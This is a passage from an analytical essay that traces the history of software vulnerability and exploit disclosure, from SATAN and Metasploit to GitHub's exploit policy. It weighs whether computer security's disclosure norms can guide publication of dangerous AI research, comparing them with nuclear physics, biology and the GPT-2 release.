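Farmer and Venema had nevertheless limited what they released. They explained in *What SATAN Is* (1995) that the program looked only for well-known problems, reported them without exploiting them, and included a tutorial on fixing each one. They also had more intrusive tools, which they did not intend to release. In *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, Brown (1995) pointed out that the flaws were all public already, but that the knowledge was hard to find and collate. SATAN revealed no secrets, but it saved attackers effort, which also lowers *C*.

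Other security people failed to stop the release, so they prepared for it. CERT/CC examined a test version of the program and published an advisory, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), two days before its release. The Los Angeles Times' *SATAN Should Deliver a Helluva Birthday* (1995) reported that several organisations had explained that week how to fix the holes SATAN would expose.

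SATAN came out on 5 April, and people downloaded it more than 10,000 times within a few weeks. The veteran security expert Donn Parker had predicted that the internet would be "completely wrecked", but a month after the release he admitted that this had not happened yet. Farmer's hopes did not come true either, as many administrators had still not acted after twenty months of free access to the scanner. *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* (Garfinkel, 1996) reported in December 1996 on a survey in which Farmer used SATAN to test much-visited websites and found nearly a third of them highly vulnerable.

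Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), sponsored by a free-speech group, compares the panic over SATAN with the reaction to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that finds vulnerabilities. The comparison is a fair warning about confident predictions of disaster. But SATAN checked for published flaws that administrators already knew how to fix, so the internet's survival is weak evidence about the effects of a tool that finds new ones.

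### Code Red and Slammer

In May 2001 eEye told Microsoft about a flaw in its web server. It waited until the patch was ready on 18 June, then published a detailed advisory without exploit code. About a month later somebody released Code Red, a worm that spread through this flaw. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours on 19 July and estimates the total cost, including later strains, at over $2.6 billion.

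Richard Smith, chief technology officer of the Privacy Foundation, blamed eEye. In *Can we afford full disclosure of security holes?* (2001), he called the damage estimates "total hype" but said that even a hundredth of a $2 billion estimate was a lot of money. He argued that eEye should have given the details only to Microsoft and told everyone else where to get the patch. He also noted, in PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned* (2001), that eEye sold a product to protect Microsoft's web server and so gained from the server's problems.

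Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, answered him five days later in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (Levy, 2001). He pointed out that Code Red's author had built on an earlier worm, which attacked a different flaw in the same web server. No details of that flaw were public, so somebody had written a worm without help from a finder. The secrecy also meant that few scanners and intrusion detection systems could recognise it. Code Red also attacked the new flaw with a more sophisticated method than the one eEye had described.

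Levy accepted that the announcement had probably triggered the worm's release, but he thought Microsoft's own advisory could have done so just as easily. Tim Toole, who had helped find the earlier worm on computers at Sandia National Laboratories, similarly theorized that the worm's author had a tested worm ready and was waiting for a new vulnerability to exploit.

If Levy and Toole were right, the shorter advisory that Smith wanted would have changed very little. Stopping the worm would have meant keeping the flaw's existence secret, and then Microsoft could not have told its customers why they needed the patch. Levy had an interest in defending full disclosure because his mailing list depended on it, but he answered Smith's complaint fairly well on technical grounds.

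They do less to answer Smith's other complaint, about what eEye did after the worm appeared. eEye published an analysis of how the worm worked, and within days somebody released a version that infected far more computers. CAIDA, an internet measurement group, describes the difference as a seemingly minor change in how the worm picked its targets. An analysis can help an attacker correct a mistake like the one in the first version, though the original author may have noticed it without help.

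Clearing eEye does not justify publishing exploit code, because eEye had not published any. In an angry reply to Smith, Maiffret mentioned that a programmer called hsj had released a working exploit for the flaw, which went far beyond eEye's advisory. He did not say when, so it is unclear whether hsj's code was available to the worm's author.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 is much clearer evidence for the critics. Litchfield had found a flaw in Microsoft's database software and presented a proof of concept at the Black Hat conference. Microsoft had released a patch in July 2002. Six months later, somebody built Slammer largely from Litchfield's code. TechTarget puts the number of infected systems at 75,000, but Fisher (2003), in *When to Shed Light*, puts it at hundreds of thousands in less than 15 minutes.

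Litchfield had followed the norms of coordinated disclosure. Users had half a year to install the patch, yet a working example still helped somebody do serious damage. He said afterwards that Slammer "shook my academic bubble" and that researchers have to consider the effects of what they release. He kept looking for flaws, and told Fisher that criminals were looking for them too.

Rauch wrote in 1999 that public discussion of buffer overruns, a common programming error, had reduced new exploits of them from ten a week to a trickle. Code Red and Slammer both later spread through buffer overruns, which also counts against this broader claim about openness.

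### Metasploit

HD Moore released the first version of Metasploit in October 2003, nine months after Slammer. He was a penetration tester, a consultant whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Moore (2010), in *Metasploit and Money*, recalls that his team relied on a pile of exploits from public and somewhat underground sources. Most were badly documented and worked only in the exact setting they were written for, so he set out to replace them with one reliable collection. He also had a political aim, which he described in Route Fifty's *How zero-day exploits can improve security* (2012). Criminals already had attack tools, and he wanted to put defenders "on the same footing".

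Reliable tools help unskilled attackers at least as much as professionals. When the second version of Metasploit came out in April 2004, other exploit writers dismissed it as a toy for "script kiddies", people who run attacks they could not write. But consultants found it useful, and contributors kept adding to it. The collection grew from 11 exploits in 2003 to a thousand in December 2012, as Rapid7 (2012) announced. Rapid7, a security company, had bought Metasploit in 2009 and kept it free. By then, Moore told TechTarget, people downloaded the installer about 65,000 times in a typical month.

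Moore also said that nearly all the recent exploits in Metasploit for browsers and similar programs had first turned up in real attacks, so some criminals had them before his team did. Other criminals may not have, and in 2012 someone added a Java exploit to Metasploit before Java's vendor, Oracle, had released a patch.

Joshua Corman, then at the internet company Akamai, coined HD Moore's Law: "Casual attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit." Analysts used it to argue both for and against the tool. If anybody can launch the attacks in Metasploit, every company needs to withstand at least those, but it can also use the tool to test itself against them. Marcus Ranum of the security company Tenable was once certain that Metasploit increased risk. He came to think that attackers and defenders drove each other to improve, and that nobody knew enough to say which side gained more.

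Metasploit became respectable without anyone showing that it did more good than harm. Demand for the tests from paying customers helped, as did the backing of an established company. Some governments were less tolerant. TechTarget reports that Germany outlawed "hacking tools" in 2007 and that Japan later made it a crime to create and spread certain malicious programs.

### GitHub's removal of a proof of concept

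By 2021 many researchers were publishing their code on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site. On 2 March that year Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email server software, and released emergency patches. Eight days later Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher in Vietnam, posted a proof of concept that combined two of the flaws. An estimated 125,000 servers were still unpatched the day before he posted it.

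GitHub removed the code within hours. A spokesperson told Franceschi-Bicchierai (*Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github*) that the code broke a rule against exploits for recently disclosed flaws that attackers were actively using. Jang said he had wanted to warn people to patch "before everything go burning". He had published the code in a form that needed some changes to work, and he did not object to its removal.

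Other researchers objected on his behalf. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021) quotes Dave Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, who was appalled that Microsoft had removed code aimed at its own product when a patch already existed. Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero regretted that sharing research with professionals also meant sharing it with attackers, but thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The researcher Marcus Hutchins replied that GitHub had removed exploits for other companies' products too. He called releasing the code while more than 50,000 servers were still unpatched "recklessness and stupid".

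Hutchins had the better argument about timing. Many criminals were eager to attack these servers, administrators already had every reason to hurry, and another demonstration could add little to the warning. Kennedy's worry about Microsoft's conflict of interest was still reasonable, because a company that owns both the vulnerable product and the place where researchers publish can just as easily silence its critics for bad reasons.

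GitHub then set out to write clearer rules and, in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021), gave the public about a month to comment on a draft. SecurityWeek reported that researchers disliked the draft, and GitHub revised it. Under the final rules, announced in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub explicitly permits dual-use code and assumes that people who post it mean well. It forbids using its platform in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, and it lets users appeal.

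GitHub's current policy allows it to restrict dual-use code in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an attack that distributes an exploit or malware through the site. It usually does this by requiring visitors to log in, and it removes code only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible.

Read strictly, this would not have covered Jang's code. GitHub removed it because attackers were exploiting the flaw, and nobody reported that they were fetching his copy from GitHub to do so. Researchers therefore had more protection after the dispute than before it.

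### Permission with restraint

Security researchers have not adopted a general ban on publishing exploits, although some countries restrict exploits by law. They do expect restraint from one another. Project Zero has its 30-day delay, CERT/CC does not distribute exploits, and SecurityFocus stopped listing them in January 2003. Farmer and Venema released a scanner but kept their more intrusive tools private. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary goes further and urges researchers to study exploits privately and publish only defensive advice.

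Nobody can enforce this restraint on everyone. If 99 researchers keep an exploit to themselves and one publishes it, attackers have it. Jang's code stayed on archive sites after GitHub removed it. The field has been able to tolerate this because most published exploits attack flaws that already have a patch, and each exploit becomes less useful as people install the patch.

### What researchers have measured

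There is reasonable evidence that disclosure makes vendors patch flaws faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched public and undisclosed flaws. Disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to patch a flaw, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

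Flaws were not randomly assigned to be published or kept quiet, so part of this difference may come from which flaws finders chose to publish. Vendors also responded faster when CERT/CC was involved, which Arora, Krishnan and colleagues thought might reflect CERT/CC's better contacts and analysis. The comparison concerns disclosure in general, so it can't show whether adding an exploit to an advisory makes a vendor respond any faster.

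Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used 14 honeypots to see how attackers respond. Honeypots are decoy computers that do no legitimate work, so attacks on them are easy to recognise. The researchers compared traffic from nine periods of five to seven days, between November 2002 and December 2003, with the known signs of attacks on 328 flaws picked at random from a public database. At the start, 210 of the flaws had patches, 80 were public without a patch, and 38 were still secret, a number that fell to five by the end.

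On average, flaws with patches attracted more attacks than either of the other groups. That does not mean that patches cause attacks, since a flaw with a patch has often been public for longer. After allowing for time, Arora and colleagues found a more complicated pattern:

| Status of the flaw | Attacks over time |
|---|---|
| Secret | Rise slowly until publication |
| Public, without a patch | Fall rapidly after publication |
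| Already public when the patch comes out | Fall with the patch, then rise gradually |
| Secret until the patch comes out | Jump at once, then decline gradually |

Supporters of full disclosure can cite the fall in attacks after flaws were published without a patch, though the evidence is thin. Their critics would expect attacks to rise, but a fall would make sense if users took precautions. The database listed only flaws that were eventually disclosed, so the "secret" group leaves out every flaw that stayed secret for good. Honeypots also attract attackers who strike at random, but not a spy who targets one particular company.

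A later study was less encouraging for full disclosure. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws whose finders had released limited information. Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more of the target systems. According to a Temple University course summary, the total number of attacks did not change; attackers did more of their work early and then moved on.

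Even if the total number of attempted attacks stays the same, earlier attacks can do more damage because fewer machines have been patched. But users who can patch or switch off a service within days would be safer sooner, because attackers lose interest in the flaw earlier.

In more recent research on exploit code, Kenna Security, which sells vulnerability management software, and the Cyentia Institute traced the histories of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited in 2019. When exploit code came out before the patch, attackers got a 47-day head start on defenders, according to an article by the researchers in SC Magazine. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that early release did not make companies fix the problem more urgently. This weakens the argument that a public exploit frightens people into acting, at least when the exploit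 comes before the patch. Kenna and Cyentia found that this was relatively rare. Every flaw in the sample had been attacked, so the study can't show whether publishing an exploit makes an attack more likely.

None of these studies can fully separate the effects of the patch, the advisory, and the exploit code that often follows. The patch and the advisory usually come out together, so when Arora and colleagues saw attacks jump after the patch for a secret flaw, attackers might have learned of it by reading the advisory, taking the patch apart as Maiffret described, or downloading somebody's exploit. Withholding exploit code would do little for users if most attackers worked from the patch, but delaying it a few weeks could prevent many attacks if most downloaded the exploit. To tell which was the case, researchers would need a large set of similar flaws that all had patches and advisories,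 with exploit code published for only a random subset.

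## The case that computer security is the closest model

Security researchers never agreed on whether published exploits do more good than harm, but most still came to follow similar rules for reporting flaws, even though nobody could have forced all of them to. Some people who work on AI think machine learning is in much the same position and should learn from security first.

The strongest version of this case is about institutions rather than whether publication helps attackers or defenders. A rule about what researchers may do or publish normally needs somebody who can enforce it, such as an editor who can reject a paper, a funder who can cancel a grant or a government that can refuse a licence. Most machine learning researchers don't depend on any one of these. They work for many companies and universities in many countries, and they can put a paper or program online the day they finish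 it, so a rule that relied on a gatekeeper would fail. Computer security's rules relied instead on reputation, credit and the threat of publication, so there is at least some evidence that such rules can work.

### Who looks to security, and for what

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) gave an early version of this view. It recommended finding best practices in fields with more mature ways of handling dual-use work, "such as computer security", and importing them where they fit. Its other three recommendations were that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that AI researchers let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, and that a wider range of people join the discussion. The paper followed a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors came from a range of institutions, including universities, OpenAI, the Electronic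 Frontier Foundation and the security company Endgame.

The workshop's participants thought red teaming, in which experts attack their own organisation's systems to find weak points, was clearly worth adopting in AI. Brundage and colleagues were less sure about other security practices. They asked whether AI needed its own procedures for reporting vulnerabilities confidentially, and whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing a finding, as security researchers do with exploits for important systems.

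They also cited biotechnology as a field worth copying, and thought biologists' public argument over what to disclose was healthy. They warned that companies might cite fear of misuse to justify secrecy that really protected them from competitors. They also doubted that restricting AI code would fully succeed on its own, since some people would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal the code.

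Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, admire security's thirty years of practice because outsiders find flaws that a company's own staff miss, and because a finder who follows the accepted process can point to it as proof of good faith. They would not copy the process unchanged, because a model's mistakes are harder to judge than a software bug. They are patient with the disorganised state of AI reporting, where researchers have several competing lists of the harms that models cause, because security also took years to reach agreement. The CVE catalogue began in 1999, and standard ways to classify weaknesses and score their severity followed only in the mid-2000s. Cattell and colleagues also list laws and government policies that now require disclosure processes, so the practice they admire no longer depends on self-governance alone.

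In a paper for Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees draw on the history of vulnerability disclosure to propose public rules for who gets early use of AI models with advanced hacking abilities. They say this would not take "heavy regulation or new licensing regimes". Comcast runs the kind of infrastructure that would qualify for early access, so its staff have an interest in the idea. Their proposal also relies on the state more than that quotation suggests. They name existing government advisory bodies that could convene the scheme, and they compare its costs to the costs of vulnerability disclosure that governments eventually helped with.

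### Four fields side by side

How closely computer security resembles machine learning is easier to judge by comparison with nuclear physics and biology, the two other sciences people usually mention.

| | Nuclear physics, 1939–41 | Biology of dangerous pathogens | Computer security | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Modest sums, but rare equipment and skill | A specialised laboratory | A computer and skill | Low for studying or adapting an open model, very high for training a leading one |
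| Main employers | Universities and research institutes | Universities and public institutes, often on grants | Security firms, software companies, universities, self-employment | Companies for leading models, universities for papers |
| Who can withhold money or permission | Journal editors, later governments | Public funders | Nobody, for the field as a whole | Nobody for most papers; employers and chip suppliers for leading models |
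| Speed of publication | About two weeks at the fastest | Months | The same day | The same day, as a preprint |
| International spread | A few laboratories in a few countries | Many countries, with some foreign work on US grants | Anywhere with an internet connection | Many countries for papers, mainly the US and China for leading models |

The physics entries describe research on uranium fission before the United States entered the Second World War. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the American bomb project, records a first federal payment of $6,000 in February 1940 and about $300,000 for sixteen projects by November 1941. The experiments were harder to copy than these sums suggest. The historian Weart notes in *Scientists with a secret* that one crucial measurement needed ingenuity and a powerful source of radioactivity, and that only two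 groups were attempting it in early 1939. The French group sent its next results to *Nature* on 7 April, and they appeared on 22 April.

The entries for computer security are based on cases such as RFPolicy, SATAN and the Exchange exploit that Nguyen Jang posted from Vietnam. An employer could punish someone like Dan Farmer but could not withdraw work he had already released.

In machine learning, industry produces most of the notable models and academia most of the publications. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6 percent, to industry and one to academia. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand for their performance, influence or historical importance, so the figure doesn't cover everything that people build. Academia wrote 68.1 percent of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11.5 percent, excluding publications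 whose authors' affiliations were unknown.

Researchers also posted about 62,500 AI papers that year on preprint servers, slightly more than they presented at conferences. Journals published twice as many, but preprint servers don't require editorial approval, so authors can still post papers that journals reject. China accounted for 17.8 percent of AI publications, Europe for 11.1 percent and India for 7.6 percent, though the authors' country was unknown for 39 percent.

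On this evidence, machine learning research looks a lot like computer security, though training leading models looks less like it, mainly because of the cost. The table can't show whether a gatekeeper makes much difference in practice, but there are cases in both physics and biology where one did.

### The fission papers

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one nucleus break up others. When news of uranium fission reached him in New York in January 1939, he saw that it might make a bomb possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on fission. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons.

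Joliot did not answer Szilard, and in March his group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who led the fission work at Columbia University, had first answered the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" But he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold back the Columbia results. Szilard's friends then won over leading British physicists, a rival group in Washington and Niels Bohr, who had some doubts. They also recruited John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

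They still needed the French to agree, but Joliot's group refused. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his group didn't believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented promise, especially one promoted by two refugees of no great standing. If the others published first, the French could lose the credit and the money they needed for research on nuclear power. They had also read a news report that wrongly suggested Americans had already announced the discovery. In early April Joliot cabled that he would publish, and the Columbia physicists gave up and released their own papers. The French results helped prompt officially supported research in Britain and Germany.

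The second attempt went much better. In spring 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded the National Research Council to set up a committee on publications. He wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send him fission papers they were unsure about publishing. He circulated these among a few colleagues and told the editors which to withhold. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates, so their authors would still get credit. RFPolicy used credit for a similar purpose sixty years later.

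Smyth praised the arrangement as purely voluntary and very successful, and Weart agrees that the government took no part in it. The secrecy probably hindered German reactor work. Shortly before Breit's committee began work, Fermi had reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for a nuclear reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable and turned instead to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of.

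So scientists can govern themselves even when the stakes are extremely high, and computer security is not the only example. But Breit had two advantages that machine learning lacks: a few editors controlled the journals, and German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told him that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The government then made the committee's work easier by drawing most American physicists into war research, until hardly any papers reached it. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

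An AI researcher who disagreed with a committee like Breit's could post the paper anyway. A pact among AI researchers would therefore be more like the 1939 agreement, which failed because one group abroad would not join.

### Grants and pathogens

In biology, by contrast, a research funder came to enforce the scientists' norms. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg, one of the leaders, worked on recombinant DNA himself. Brundage and colleagues credit the conference with promoting a moratorium on certain experiments and starting research into biological containment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then turned the scientists' approach into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its grants, so a biologist who broke the rules risked the laboratory's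 funding as well as the disapproval of colleagues.

Funders have found it harder to control what scientists publish once the work is done. By 2011, two NIH-funded teams, one Dutch and one American, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. A board that advised the US government recommended leaving key details out of their papers, but it later changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. By the time the board saw the papers, the experiments had succeeded and several people knew how they were done. The US government has since tried to act earlier, by deciding which experiments to fund.

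It has recently gone much further. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger harmful properties, until officials had a new policy (Axios, *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research*, 2025). Two days later, NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work and said it intended to suspend existing funding (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*).

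The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released on 28 July 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and restricts certain research abroad. Cobb explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) that earlier rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on what the research might lead to. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

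Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the American Society for Microbiology has warned the restrictions could weaken the country's response to outbreaks. It adds that the new oversight and reporting rules may also apply to privately funded researchers. But the policy's strongest sanction is the loss of federal money.

A similar threat would have some effect on machine learning, since most of the papers come from universities, where many researchers depend on grants. It would have almost no effect on the companies that made 87 of 2025's notable models. Cancelling a grant would not stop OpenAI or Alibaba from training a model, just as it would not have stopped eEye from publishing its advisory.

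### Capital and chips

The most serious institutional objection is that AI companies also depend on specialised chips, which a government could cut off. David Litchfield could look for bugs with a computer and his own skill, but training a leading model takes a data centre full of these chips, and Stanford HAI reports that training runs can last more than 100 days. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Governments could never have inspected every bug-finder, but they could inspect a few large companies and their suppliers. On this view, a chip factory may be a point of control for AI, as John Tate's office once was in its field, and self-governance is a poor substitute for supervision that would work.

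Part of the answer is that there are somewhat more companies than it may seem. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, twenty equal firms score 500, and anything above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. The developers of frontier models scored about 490 in 2025.

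The index was far higher by nationality, rising from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, although the second figure rests on just 23 models released by July. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025 and American ones 68, and those two shares alone put that year's index at about 4,000. Stanford HAI, using a different selection of Epoch AI's data, counts 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, while its web summary, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives 59 and 35. These counts can't settle which country is ahead, but on any of them, a licence that only American companies needed would miss a large share of the models. The American and Chinese governments would have to supervise their companies on similar terms, and a country that refused would be in the position Joliot was in.

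The cost of training also stops being an obstacle once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because other people can then run and alter the model without training it again. In 2025, unrestricted release of the weights was the second most common way to release a notable model. In July 2026, Chinese models with open weights drew about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but plenty of people evidently use models that their developers can no longer withdraw. People who study and modify such models are about as hard to supervise as security researchers.

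This reply works better for open models than for the most capable closed ones. An index based on the number of releases gives a minor model the same weight as the best one, so a score of 490 may hide a very small group of leading developers. In the most common type of release for notable models in 2025, the company kept the weights and let customers send requests to the model. This applied to 45 of 95 models, and a regulator would know which companies to visit because they still hold the weights.

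Defenders of the security model can question whether AI companies should be compared with bug-finders. When an outsider finds a flaw in a company's model, the company is in the position Microsoft was in. Like AI companies, Microsoft was rich, easy to find and within reach of governments, yet outsiders had to press it for years before it took their reports seriously. Independent finders are not made unnecessary because a government could supervise the vendor, and they are as scattered in AI as they were in security.

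An AI company deciding whether to release a model with a dangerous capability resembles a researcher deciding whether to publish an exploit. But the company has investors, a head office and a chip supplier, so governments have ways to stop it that they never had with an anonymous member of the Bugtraq mailing list.

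## The case that the model fails for dangerous capabilities

Even if AI researchers could copy computer security's institutions exactly, its disclosure rules might not suit AI. Someone who reports a vulnerability to the vendor and then publishes it relies on the vendor to write a patch and on users to install it. For some dangerous uses of AI, nobody can write or install a patch.

Shevlane and Dafoe set out this argument in detail in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They thought AI researchers were adopting computer security's conclusions along with its vocabulary, without checking whether those conclusions held for AI. Dafoe was not hostile to the comparison itself, since he had co-written the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues that recommended learning from computer security.

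### What a publication gives each side

In international relations, the offence-defence balance is the ease of attacking compared with the ease of defending. Shevlane and Dafoe applied the idea to publishing knowledge, asking whether publication would help people who want to misuse the knowledge more than people who want to prevent the misuse.

Publication does little for attackers who would have worked out the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another. Researchers often go further and say that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning and think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That advice is good for people writing a norm but less useful to a laboratory whose rival has refused to follow one. The Columbia physicists published their results in April 1939 when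 they faced such a rival.

Attackers also have to find and understand published research before they can use it, and they may need money, equipment or skills that no paper can supply. Defensive research sometimes helps them too, since the design of a system that detects attacks may show how to avoid detection.

Defenders may already know about the danger or be unable to act on the details. A warning is most valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and its defenders don't know where to look. It adds little if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology.

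Defenders then need a defence, and how much publication helps them depends on how many people it prompts to work on one, whether a good one is possible, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. A website's owner can fix a flaw once for all visitors, but when a common door lock has a flaw, the owner of every building that uses it has to fix it separately.

Shevlane and Dafoe put no numbers on these factors, so two people can apply them carefully to the same paper and still disagree. The factors are more useful for comparing fields.

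### The attackers who gain most

Publishing a finding most helps attackers who are capable enough to use it but not capable enough to have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". In the made-up example below, each percentage is the chance that an attacker can carry out a new kind of attack.

| Attacker | Nothing published | Paper published | Ready-made tool published |
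|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Criminal gang | 10% | 60% | 95% |
| State agency | 90% | 98% | 99% |

The paper raises the gang's chances by 50 points but the amateur's by only 2 and the agency's by only 8. The tool extends the zone down to the amateur, who gains 70 points. The zone can also extend upwards. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, the agency would start at 0 percent as well, and the paper alone would raise its chances by 98 points.

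AI researchers can publish an idea, the code or the trained weights, and each helps different people. The idea most helps skilled attackers who would have fallen just short of it on their own. The code most helps those who couldn't have written it from the paper, and the weights most help those who can't afford to train the model. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that withholding the weights may still stop many poorer attackers. They are replying to supporters of openness, who often say that a hostile government could build the model anyway.

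### Software, viruses, locks and bombs

Software vulnerabilities do well on most of these factors. Attackers have a fair chance of finding a given flaw themselves, because programs have a constant supply of flaws and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. The vendor can often write a patch within weeks, and many programs then install it automatically.

Shevlane and Dafoe somewhat overstate how well patching works when they write that patches fully resolve a vulnerability. Some patches fail, and many users are slow to install them. Still, the comparison with other fields doesn't depend on patching being perfect.

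Research on making a dangerous virus helps defenders only if they can counter it. They can develop treatments for some viruses in reasonable time, which may favour publication, but they can't for others. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine for HIV.

The master-key case is closer to computer security, the field its researcher, Matt Blaze, came from. In 2003 he showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. He wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of replacing the whole system. Landlords and hotels around the world would have had to change their locks by hand and give up a convenience they had paid for. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible. He had followed computer security's disclosure norms in a field where the fix was far more expensive.

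The case for disclosure is weakest for nuclear weapons. If scientists had published methods of enriching uranium in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but not much better at protecting their own, because knowing how to build an enrichment centrifuge doesn't help a country build better bunkers. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that an attacker who fears retaliation may hold back, so the spread of nuclear weapons can also deter attacks.

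### Swire's earlier model

The legal scholar Peter Swire had tackled a similar puzzle sixteen years earlier. Security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warned Americans that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argued that each is right in some circumstances. He sorted cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

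| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Open source | Information sharing |
| Helps defenders little | Public domain | Military and intelligence |

A programmer who publishes source code may hear from strangers who have found mistakes in it, but an army that publishes a map of its minefields shows the enemy where to walk and learns very little in return.

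Swire also explained why secrecy tends to fail in computing. A hidden defence works best against the first attack, before anybody has learned about it. Hackers can probe a firewall or a popular program thousands of times with almost no effort and learn from each attempt, so hiding its weaknesses gives less protection than hiding a minefield.

Dave Aitel of the security firm Immunity objected to Swire's view that computer and physical security do not differ in kind. He pointed out that people can tell when someone has stolen their chair, but often can't tell when someone has hacked their computer. This is a real difference, but a model like Swire's can easily include it, and Shevlane and Dafoe's version accounts for whether defenders can detect an attack.

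Swire mainly asked when ordinary computer security should depart from openness. Shevlane and Dafoe used the same kind of comparison to ask whether openness was a good default for AI at all.

### Weaknesses in social life

AI does work that normally takes human intelligence, so people can use it to impersonate others. Impersonation often exploits an ordinary social habit, such as trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe thought such habits would, on average, be much harder to change than software. Telling the public to be more suspicious is a poor fix, because people may also stop believing things that are true.

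They were also doubtful about software that detects machine-made text or speech. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can keep only the outputs that get past it. Even a good detector may be too expensive or intrusive to use.

Large technology companies, at least, can protect themselves, since they employ many AI researchers and are likely to discover the relevant methods even if no one publishes them. This weakens the case for publishing, because the defenders best able to use the research need it least.

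Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does. They called their analysis preliminary and expected some kinds of AI research to differ from others. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out all benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, economic growth and public scrutiny of powerful laboratories, so research that would make misuse worse could still be worth publishing.

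### GPT-2 and the borrowed vocabulary

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model could continue a passage of text for a page or more, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

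OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August. It also gave some outside researchers early access to the biggest ones so they could study the risks. Synced (2019) reported the release of the full model on 5 November.

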